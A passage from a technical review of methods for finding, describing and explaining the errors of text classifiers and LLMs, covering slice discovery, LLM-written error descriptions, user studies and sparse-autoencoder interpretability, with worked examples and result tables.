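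Precision also depended on the choice of embedding. For real trained classifiers, it was nearly 15 points lower with the classifier's own internal representation than with a separate, general-purpose image model. The gap was much smaller for shortcuts, presumably because a classifier that relies on a feature also represents it.

SEAL, a tool from Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), takes roughly the 2% of texts with the highest loss and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that alternately assigns each text to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres, until the groups stop changing. The tool represents each text by its embedding from the classifier's final layer. A language model then proposes a name for each group, and the researchers measured accuracy on every text in the evaluation set that matched the name.

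On Yelp reviews, the classifier was 95% accurate overall, but 85% accurate on 231 reviews of movie theaters and 72% accurate on 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. The movie theater result is unlikely to be chance, since it means about 35 errors where 12 would be expected. The waterfront result comes from only three errors. Eleven random reviews would contain three or more about 1.5% of the time, which isn't rare enough to be convincing when a tool has looked at many groups. Both figures are also somewhat biased, because the errors that suggested each group are also counted in its accuracy.

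SEAL also found faulty labels. Groups with names such as "terrible food" contained complaints that the classifier had correctly called negative but whose reference label was "positive".

### Results on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) contains the most systematic test on text classification. It introduced a benchmark, DEIM, and a clustering method, Edisa. Edisa resembles Domino, but replaces the reference label with an error distance, the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities. If a positive review gets a 0.12 probability of "positive", the distance for that label is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If it gets 0.45, the distance is 0.55. Edisa can therefore separate confident mistakes from near misses, whereas Domino's formula treats both as a positive text labelled negative.

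Edisa learns its groups from labelled texts and then assigns new, unlabelled texts to them. It flags a new text as a likely error if the classifier has low accuracy on that text's group. The table shows how many of the flagged texts the classifier had misclassified, averaged over nine datasets. "Lowest confidence" flags the texts that the classifier labelled with the least confidence.

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random choice |
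|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Domino was no better at finding errors than picking the texts the classifier was least confident about, which requires no clustering. Edisa was better, but most of its lead with BERT came from three datasets of toxic comments that mention gender, race or religion. On those, 75% of the texts it flagged were errors, against 49% of the texts picked by low confidence. On the other six datasets, the figures were 57% and 52%. Some of the samples were also tiny. For BERT on SST-2, Edisa flagged 27 sentences, which included two more errors than those picked by low confidence.

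Edisa was much weaker at explaining errors than at flagging them. Hua and colleagues took errors with a known feature, such as a negation or a comparison, mixed them with random texts and checked whether the methods would group them. Edisa recovered 59% of the texts with the feature, and Domino recovered 54%. For both methods, only 19% of the texts in the error groups had the feature, so a developer reading a group would have to spot a property that about four out of five of its texts lack.

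The team also tried using the groups to correct the classifier, by reversing its label on flagged texts. On a two-label task, this raises accuracy only if the classifier mislabeled more than half of those texts. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa, again mainly on toxic comments, and fell slightly for ELECTRA.

Edisa needs a lot of labelled data. Its creators recommend a labelled set at least twice as large as the set of texts to be checked. It also puts each text in exactly one group, so a review that is sarcastic and contains negation can't count towards both groups. Finally, it works only with encoder models such as BERT, not with the LLMs that now do much of the classifying. Edisa's creators acknowledged this limitation, and *CASPER* (2026), which covers testing LLM-based systems, also lists it.

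### Asking a person about a few texts

Clustering relies on a guess about which similarities matter. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025) have a person decide this by answering a limited number of questions. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answers "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, possibly because it associates cold places with the north. The program would look for a similar error, such as GPT-5's wrong answer on whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south. A person would then confirm that the two errors belong together, and the program would use that answer to choose the next question.

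The experiment used online comments labelled for toxicity and the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM. It trained a simple classifier to predict which comments belonged to a slice, and the program selected which comments to label for membership next. Selecting the comments with the least certain predictions worked best. On a slice called "disagree", based on reactions to the comments, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 membership labels, 2% of the 12,504 available.

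That figure is the accuracy of sorting comments into the slice, not of detecting toxicity. It is hard to judge without knowing how rare the slice is. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers, probably because certain words identify them. For the "disagree" and "sad" slices, a simpler classifier barely improved over its first 1,000 answers.

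The slices were already marked in the dataset, and those labels replaced a live annotator's answers. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn the boundaries of a known group with little annotation, but not whether it would discover an error pattern that nobody had defined.

### When a slice contains only the failures

Suppose the invented test set includes 100 reviews of horror films, and the classifier gets 8 of them wrong, the same rate as everywhere else. A clustering program that favours groups with many errors might return those 8 reviews with two correctly classified ones. A developer would see the group's 80% error rate and conclude that the classifier does badly on horror reviews. Adding more of them to the training data would then be wasted effort.

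Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often such misleading groups arise. They showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli, and asked them to describe where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

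Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from another program called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when a group looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, that description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Students also often disagreed about what a group had in common. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. The study used pictures, and texts may be harder still, since people can't take in 20 reviews at a glance.

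Word rules largely avoid the problem, because a rule such as "contains 'not'" applies to every text with the word, including those the classifier gets right. But many properties have no reliable keywords. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, tried to collect all the hotel reviews that discuss location. Searching for the word "location" found 6% of them, and a longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, found 65%.

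Their tool, SemSlicer, asks an LLM about each text instead. The developer states a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, "Is the text related to Muslim?" The more accurate versions add eight sample answers from GPT-4. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for the whole dataset. The question doesn't mention the classifier's predictions, so nothing in it favors texts that the classifier got wrong. For the horror reviews, the goal would be to collect all 100, and the 8% error rate would show that they had no special problem to repair.

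Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices already marked in existing datasets. The average F1 score was 63% for the simplest version, 72% for the best automatic one and 76% when a person helped to write the question. Sorting 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers. Some scores were very low, partly because of errors in the reference data. The best automatic version, for example, scored 30% on comments about men. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake in four low-scoring slices, and judged that 24 of them did belong.

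Imperfect slices were still good enough to reveal weak spots. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 true slices. The automatic version of SemSlicer identified all 7 and wrongly flagged one other.

However, SemSlicer can underestimate the size of a problem. A toxicity classifier was 93.5% accurate overall but only 82.8% accurate on comments about gay people. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, the classifier's accuracy was 87.8%, because the wrongly included comments were easier to classify. This reduced the apparent shortfall from nearly 11 points to less than 6, which might have gone unnoticed in a smaller dataset.

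The developer also has to state the right criterion. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher had wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and mostly agreed with the slices from a second run that used that criterion.

SemSlicer can't suggest a criterion itself, so Yang and colleagues see slice discovery as complementary, a source of hypotheses for their tool to check.

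## Describing groups of errors in plain language

Suppose a classifier sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. It mislabels "How many miles is it to Leeds?", "How many pounds does a brick weigh?" and "What is the height of Everest in feet?". The three questions have no word in common, so a search for word patterns could miss the connection, but an LLM given all three might describe them as "questions about quantities". That description helps a developer only if it separates the errors from the questions the classifier gets right. If the classifier correctly labels "How many legs does a spider have?" and most other questions about quantities, the description is too broad.

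### Comparing wrong predictions with right ones

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for describing how two sets of texts differ. To explain errors, a developer can use the misclassified texts as one set and the correctly classified texts as the other. GPT-3 is given five texts from each set and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Five texts may not be typical of their set, so the method repeats this step with other samples until it has 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then judges which text fits a description better in each of 400 random pairs, with one text from each set. The best descriptions are those for which the verifier most often picks the text from the set being described.

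The researchers tried this on 54 two-label datasets for which people had already described the positive class, and checked whether any of the top five descriptions came close to the human one. Without a verifier, a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters produced a close description for 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised the figure to 31%, fine-tuning GPT-3 for the task raised it to 61%, and switching to the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. Sometimes the method's description was better than the human one. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences, but the method described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is what the dataset's creators had collected.

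A later version, D5, also takes a goal, such as understanding which texts a model gets wrong, so that it can ignore irrelevant differences. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, score a description h by its validity:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over set A − average of T(h, x) over set B.

T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x. If T is always 0 or 1, V is the share of errors that fit the description minus the share of correct predictions that fit it. An LLM estimates T to filter the candidate descriptions, and people can then check the remaining ones on texts that D5 hasn't used. The table applies the formula to the previous section's invented test set, which has 80 errors and 920 correct predictions.

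| Description | Errors that fit | Correct predictions that fit | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 30 of 80 | 30 of 920 | 0.34 |
| Longer than 50 words | 56 of 80 | 344 of 920 | 0.33 |
| Contains "not bad" | 10 of 80 | 2 of 920 | 0.12 |
| Contains "film" | 48 of 80 | 552 of 920 | 0 |

The validity score for "film" is zero, as it should be, but the score for long reviews is almost as high as the score for "not". The formula compares the share of errors that fit a description with the share of correct predictions that fit it. It ignores how far correct predictions outnumber errors, so a broad description can score well. Developers should also look at the error ratio.

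D5 often missed the right description. On 300 artificial problems with known answers, the best version, which used GPT-4, found the known answer 27% of the time. It succeeded 15% of the time without the goal and 8% without the filter. The problems were deliberately hard, because each pair of sets also differed in a more obvious way, such as one being in English and the other in French.

### Why first descriptions are too broad

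An LLM given only the errors can't determine which of their shared properties also appear in the correct predictions. A general phrase is also a safe answer because it fits every example.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of GPT-3.5 describing groups of images from their captions. When GPT-3.5 read only captions of pictures that contained apples, it described the group as "fruit". When it also read captions from outside the group, it answered "apple". The second group was pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but left out the emptiness, because captions mention cars that are present but rarely mention their absence. If a classifier gets reviews wrong because they contain no outright praise or criticism, a description of those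 reviews could miss that absence in the same way.

Their method, IntegrAI, uses counterexamples to refine descriptions. An LLM first describes a group after reading 15 texts from inside it and 5 from outside. The program then finds the outside text that most resembles the description and the inside text that least resembles it, adds both to the prompt and asks for a new description. For the highways, two rounds produced "a clear and uncongested highway during the night". Across many groups of pictures, the average benefit was small. On a 100-point measure of similarity to the correct name, descriptions scored 65.1 without outside examples, 67.0 with them and 68.0 after ten rounds, with standard errors of about 3 points.

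### DISCERN: describe, check and rewrite

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DiScErN*, built a similar loop for text classifiers. Their method, DISCERN, has five steps:

1. It clusters labelled texts by their embeddings, separately for each reference label, and keeps the clusters with an above-average error rate. Clusters typically contain 10 to 60 texts.
2. GPT-3.5 reads a cluster and writes a one-line description.
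3. Mixtral, an open LLM, decides for each text whether the description fits. A description passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside it.
4. If the description fails, GPT-3.5 reads the texts it fitted inside and outside the cluster, reasons about what went wrong and rewrites it, up to five times.
5. GPT-3.5 writes new texts that fit the final description, and the developer retrains the classifier with them.

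A description can reach the pass mark even if most of the texts it fits are outside the cluster. For example, if a cluster has 40 texts and 400 other texts have the same label, a description that fits 33 texts inside the cluster and 79 outside it would pass. The check also compares the cluster with other texts, not wrong predictions with right ones. A developer can therefore use a good description to find where many errors occur, but not to distinguish the texts in the cluster that the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

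To test whether the descriptions were useful, Menon and Srivastava retrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with 1,000 added texts. The most important comparison is with texts that GPT-3.5 wrote after reading examples from the same clusters but no description. The three datasets were TREC (questions of six types), AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and a set of tweets about COVID labelled by sentiment.

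| Added texts based on | TREC | AG News | COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Examples only | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| Examples and first description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Examples and refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

On AG News the refined descriptions clearly helped, and their lead was statistically significant. On the other two datasets they added about one point over examples alone, and nearly all of the large gain on TREC came without any description. With 500 added texts, the refined descriptions led by half a point or less on every dataset. The researchers measured accuracy on the same texts that supplied the clusters, so all the gains might be smaller on new texts. The comparison between the last three rows is fairer because all three methods had that advantage.

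Results with RoBERTa were also mixed. With 1,000 added texts, refined descriptions scored 88.5% on TREC and 67.0% on AG News, compared with 85.3% and 62.0% for examples alone, but the AG News scores varied by about ten points between training runs. With 500 added texts on AG News, refined descriptions did worst.

Rewriting the descriptions mattered less when a stronger LLM wrote them. With GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-3.5, DistilBERT's accuracy on AG News was 86.4% with the first descriptions and 86.9% with the rewritten ones. On TREC, accuracy was higher with the first descriptions (81.1%) than with the rewritten ones (79.6%). Newer LLMs may therefore need fewer rounds of rewriting, or none.

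Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to choose real, unlabelled texts for annotation. This generally worked better than choosing at random. Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident is simpler and usually worked better still, especially when the budget was small.

They also tested whether descriptions help people recognise texts from a weak cluster. Twenty-four online workers saw either a description or some example texts, then judged whether each of six new texts belonged to the cluster. The new texts from outside the cluster closely resembled ones inside it.

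| Workers saw | Correct judgements | Time | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts | 62.5% | 185 seconds | 3.00 |
| A description | 79.2% | 177 seconds | 3.83 |

If half the workers saw each kind of material, the percentages correspond to 45 and 57 correct judgements out of 72. The paper reports a marginally significant difference only for helpfulness. The study used only one or two clusters per dataset, so a single good description could account for much of the advantage. Recognising a cluster is easier than predicting an error, since the classifier may label many of the cluster's texts correctly.

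### Searching for new failures

A fixed test set may contain too few errors of one kind to show where a weakness begins and ends. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *PROBELLM*, has an LLM write new questions instead. It starts from existing benchmark questions and builds a tree, in which each new question is a variation on an earlier one or a deliberate move to a new topic. To choose which question v to build on next, it computes

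p(v) + β√(ln N(u) / N(v)).

Here p(v) is the share of questions built on v that the tested model got wrong, N(v) is the number of times the search has used v, and N(u) is the same count for u, the question v came from. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, the second favours questions the search has rarely used, and β sets the balance between them. The question-writing LLM can search the web or run Python code to establish the correct answers, which reduces the risk of marking the tested model wrong because of an incorrect reference answer.

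ProbeLLM then groups the failures. Embedding the questions alone would mostly group them by topic, so an LLM first describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and the program embeds the question together with that description. To name a group, an LLM reads a few failures from its centre and several from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. In the question classifier example, "How many miles is it to Leeds?" might be paired with "How many trains go to Leeds?". The LLM would then be less likely to name the group "questions about quantities", because that name also fits the question the classifier got right.

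Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 LLMs, starting from five benchmarks. The models answered 31% to 90% of the generated questions incorrectly, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures measure how well the search finds hard questions, not the models' ordinary error rates. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ProbeLLM found 11 groups averaging about 14 failures each, whereas the failures on existing benchmarks formed two groups averaging 114. Smaller groups can be described more specifically, but they could also split one fault into several. For the five models with published figures, the clustering set aside 32% to 51% of failures as noise, leaving them unexplained.

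Fine-tuning models on 150 to 200 of the failures reduced their errors on similar questions and left their general benchmark scores about the same. Fine-tuning on more failures brought no further gain.

ProbeLLM needs questions whose answers it can verify, and sentiment is harder to verify than arithmetic. Like ErrorMap, it has little to analyze when a classifier outputs only a label.

### Recovering weaknesses that researchers already know

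A description of a group of errors is easier to check when the model's failure patterns are already known. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets with a topic label on each question. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions sorted by subject, and MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 skills. A subject or skill counted as a known failure pattern if the LLM got at least one in three of its questions wrong, which is a ratio of wrong to right answers of 0.5. In MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, which together accounted for 37.6%.

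The team then tested whether four methods could describe these patterns from the questions alone. In direct prompting, GPT-4o read all the wrongly answered questions and listed what they had in common. The other methods were D5, IntegrAI and mapper graphs, which link overlapping clusters of embeddings and merge neighbours that contain many errors. Another LLM, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), where 3 is moderate and 4 is strong. Its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's (weighted kappa 0.84). The table shows the average rating of the best match for each pattern.

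| Errors made by | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
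| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting had the highest average, about 3.6, and came near a strong match in several rows. IntegrAI averaged 2.9, with a best score of 3.25 when it was also given the tested LLM's reasoning. Clustering itself may not explain the lower scores, since mapper graphs also cluster embeddings and had both the highest and the lowest score in the table.

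The two scores above 4 are less impressive than they look. GPT-3.5 did badly enough on MMLU's five mathematics subjects that each one counted as a failure pattern. A method could therefore score well by listing the questions' topics, without working out which topics caused errors. The ratings also don't penalize extra descriptions that are false. This may inflate the score of direct prompting, which isn't given the correctly answered questions and so can't check whether its descriptions fit those too.

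Descriptions often got lower ratings because they were too broad. For abstract algebra, IntegrAI's description was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" and got a 3, while the description from direct prompting mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups and got a 4. Giving the methods the LLM's written reasoning had mixed effects on the ratings. Where it lowered them, the descriptions tended to be more about how complex a problem was or how many steps it took, and less about its subject.

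### Teaching people where a model fails

IntegrAI's original purpose was to teach people when to rely on a model. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with MMLU questions. Participants working alone got 52.8% right, GPT-3.5 alone got 72.9%, and participants using GPT-3.5 got 75.0%. Participants who used GPT-3.5 after lessons based on IntegrAI's descriptions got 74.4%, so the lessons made no difference. Similar lessons raised people's accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6% when they used an image model to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs.

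Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants could already tell from GPT-3.5's short explanations when its answers were uncertain. Stringham and colleagues blame the measure as well as the descriptions. A participant can correctly expect GPT-3.5 to get an abstract algebra question wrong and still not know the answer. If GPT-3.5 gets 45% of such questions right and the participant gets 40%, learning to distrust GPT-3.5 and answering alone will lower the team's accuracy.

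They therefore repeated the study with the same descriptions but a different task. Participants decided whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, or said they were uncertain, rather than answering the questions themselves. They judged the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. After a pilot with online workers produced careless answers and misunderstandings, the team recruited 20 doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

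Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when GPT-3.5 would fail. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The improvement was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. But the results differed greatly by subject.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
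|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named all but one of the subjects on which people improved and none of the four on which they got worse. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to those four anyway. They learned from the lessons that GPT-3.5 does well on questions related to sociology, and apparently applied this to moral scenarios, where they predicted failure 16 times before the lessons and 3 times after. Many probably also applied a warning about mathematics and quantitative calculations to machine learning and statistics. An overly broad description can therefore make people worse at predicting errors, even if it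 is accurate for the texts it was based on.

Part of the overall improvement may come from how the study scored answers. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to them was "uncertain". Participants got 0% of these right before the lessons and 63% after. If all questions counted equally in the overall score, these five added about 16 points, roughly equal to the whole average gain. The improvement on subjects that the descriptions named is better evidence that people learned something about GPT-3.5, but the study had no comparison group that took the test twice without the lessons.

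### Does a description that fits name the cause?

*CB-SLICE* points out that earlier programs for finding weak groups don't explain what causes the errors. Adding a sentence that describes a group doesn't necessarily explain the cause either. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, attributes errors to a property if images with that property have a much higher error rate than images with the same label that lack it. But a property that merely accompanies the real cause can also pass this test.

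Suppose the question classifier gets 20 of 50 questions about quantities wrong, or 40%, but only 4% of other questions. The description "questions about quantities" would easily pass a test that compares these error rates. Suppose also that 18 of the 20 errors occur in the 25 questions that name a unit, such as miles or pounds. The error rate is 72% for those and 8% for the other questions about quantities, so the narrower description identifies the fault much more closely. Even then, the unit might not cause the errors. For example, questions with units might also tend to have unusual wording, and the wording could be the cause.

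Researchers can easily read a cause into a description that fits. Zhong and colleagues used D5 to compare texts that only a model fine-tuned on MNLI classified correctly with texts that only a model fine-tuned on SNLI did. In D5's output, informal language was more common in one set, and human raters confirmed a difference of 8 percentage points, a third of the automatic filter's estimate. The researchers suggested that MNLI's greater variety of genres had prepared its model for informal language. But by the paper's definitions, informal language was more common in the set the MNLI model got wrong, so the variety of genres can't explain the difference. The researchers warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes.

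Editing the texts is a better test. A developer could change "How many miles is it to Leeds?" to "How far is it to Leeds?", which needs the same kind of answer but names no unit. If the classifier then gets most of the edited questions right, naming a unit probably contributed to the errors. Replacing "Leeds" with "York" in separate copies of the original questions would show how often an irrelevant edit also corrects the error.

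Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022. They had used their method to compare the spam and non-spam messages in a popular dataset, without looking at any classifier's errors, and found that spam contained more hyperlinks. They then took ten genuine messages about their own research, all with links, and ran them through a RoBERTa classifier that was 99% accurate on the dataset's own texts. It classified all ten as spam, and all ten as non-spam after the researchers removed the links. Ten messages from one research group are a small sample, but the complete reversal is strong evidence that links caused these errors.

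Retraining is a weaker test of cause. If a classifier improves after a developer adds texts that fit a description, the description may be right, or the classifier may have just needed more texts on that topic. The added texts should at least improve the classifier more than an equal number that an LLM writes without the description. On TREC, texts based on DISCERN's descriptions did so by only about one point, so most of the improvement there isn't evidence that the descriptions identified the cause.

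## Internal features and the model's own account of its error

Editing a text can show that a link or a unit of measurement contributed to an error, but not what the classifier computed to get from the text to the label. For more evidence, developers can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If the classifier is an LLM, they can also ask it why it chose the label.

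### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input. To find out whether BERT represents negated criticism, a developer could collect sentences with and without it, record the 768 numbers that BERT computes for each sentence, and train logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain the information, although the sentiment classifier may not use it. The developer also has to think of negated criticism first and label examples of it.

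A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that guess. It is a small neural network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature for the current token, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|,

where x̂ is the rewritten activation. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Some versions fix the number of active features instead. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a BERT news classifier with 6,144 features, of which only 8 are active for any token.

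The features come without names, so a person or an LLM has to read the texts in which a feature is most active and describe what they share. In the news classifier, one feature responds to Nintendo consoles and another to nuclear weapons. These names fit only the strongest activations. At lower strengths, the nuclear weapons feature responds to international conflict in general.

A developer can test what a feature does by setting it to zero and running the rest of the model. The second toy sentiment model, for example, adds +2.0 to the logit when "not" and "bad" occur together. An ideal autoencoder would find a feature for negated criticism, and setting it to zero would lower the logit of "The film was not bad" from −2.0 to −4.0. The original toy model has no such feature. The two models give the same prediction, but a developer could tell from their internal features which one can combine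 the words.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to repair a classifier with a deliberate fault. The classifier, a linear probe on the very small language model Pythia-70M, read short professional biographies and labelled each person a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

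The repair method, called SHIFT, begins by finding the features that affect the classifier's loss. For each feature a, the effect is

L(x with a set to 0) − L(x).

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so the team estimated it with integrated gradients, using ten steps. This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read texts from a general collection in which it was active and looked at which output words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

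They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the table's third column.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Label matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
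| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses. A test set with the same bias as the training data would have hidden these errors. SHIFT therefore found the cause of errors that didn't appear in the available data.

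The human judgements, made without the balanced labels, did as well overall as a selection made with them, and better in the worst group. The same procedure didn't work with individual neurons, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to be evidence that autoencoders are needed. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model takes its context into account. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. Most of the repair therefore seems to depend on single words such as "she".

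The post's simplest alternative was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new probe. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, this reached 86.5%, a little below SHIFT without retraining. At an earlier layer it reached 93.7%, slightly above SHIFT's best result. A developer with only the biased biographies would have little basis for choosing the earlier layer, but the comparison still shows that the task doesn't require an autoencoder.

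SHIFT's remaining advantage is that nobody has to suspect gender beforehand. That advantage is small here because "he" and "she" predict the label so well that a search for word patterns would probably have found them. The post attributes this to the dataset rather than the method, and recommends testing SHIFT on data where the unwanted signal isn't tied to particular words.

Removing features can also remove information that the model needs. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this on a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. Removing selected features reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender, while the model could still recognise which group a name suggests. The best selection method depended on the bias. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked for professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for education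 levels.

### Which features accompany the errors?

While SHIFT starts from the features that affect a classifier's loss, Kerrigan and colleagues start from its errors. For each feature, they build a confusion matrix from all the articles in which the feature is active on at least one token. They can then rank the features by, for example, the share of those articles that the classifier labels "business" when the reference label is "science and technology". Each feature thus defines a slice of texts that a developer can read without first choosing a topic or keyword.

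Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking shows only correlation. Rare features can also rank high by chance, as other small slices can. The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, although weak ones are often unrelated to the feature's main subject. For instance, a feature for the Space Shuttle was slightly active on "shuttled" in a story that wasn't about space.

Some features with high error rates were active in articles that were hard to classify. The researchers saw only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the reference label was wrong. Reading the whole article would help. To test whether a feature causes the errors, the developer could set it to zero in the misclassified articles and count how many labels change.

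### Rebuilding a detector from named features

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, went further and made named features the classifier's only input. They began with a version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, fine-tuned to tell human writing from AI writing. Errors matter because schools and journals use such detectors to judge people's work.

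The team applied sparse autoencoders at four layers and had an LLM describe each feature in at most 20 words. To check each description, they had the LLM use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 other texts. They kept a feature only if the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was at least 0.7. They then used logistic regression on the remaining features to classify texts, so each prediction is a sum of contributions from described features.

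The table gives F1 scores on texts like those in the training data and on three other collections. The third row uses features from Gemma before it was fine-tuned.

| Classifier | Similar texts | Collection 1 | Collection 2 | Collection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features of the detector | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
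| Measures of grammar and punctuation | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The classifier in the second row is the most useful for explaining the detector's errors, because it has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. The one in the third row is better at classifying unfamiliar texts, but because it is a different classifier, its features don't explain why the fine-tuned detector fails.

These results don't show that autoencoders improve accuracy. Dugan and colleagues didn't train a plain linear probe on the original Gemma's activations, so the gain on unfamiliar texts may come from skipping the fine-tuning. They cite earlier comparisons, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than plain linear probes. They regard interpretability as the main benefit.

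The features were most revealing on a set of academic peer reviews. Every classifier the team trained was almost perfect on this set, so the team suspected that the classifiers were using shortcuts. The strongest features included several formatting habits.

| Feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
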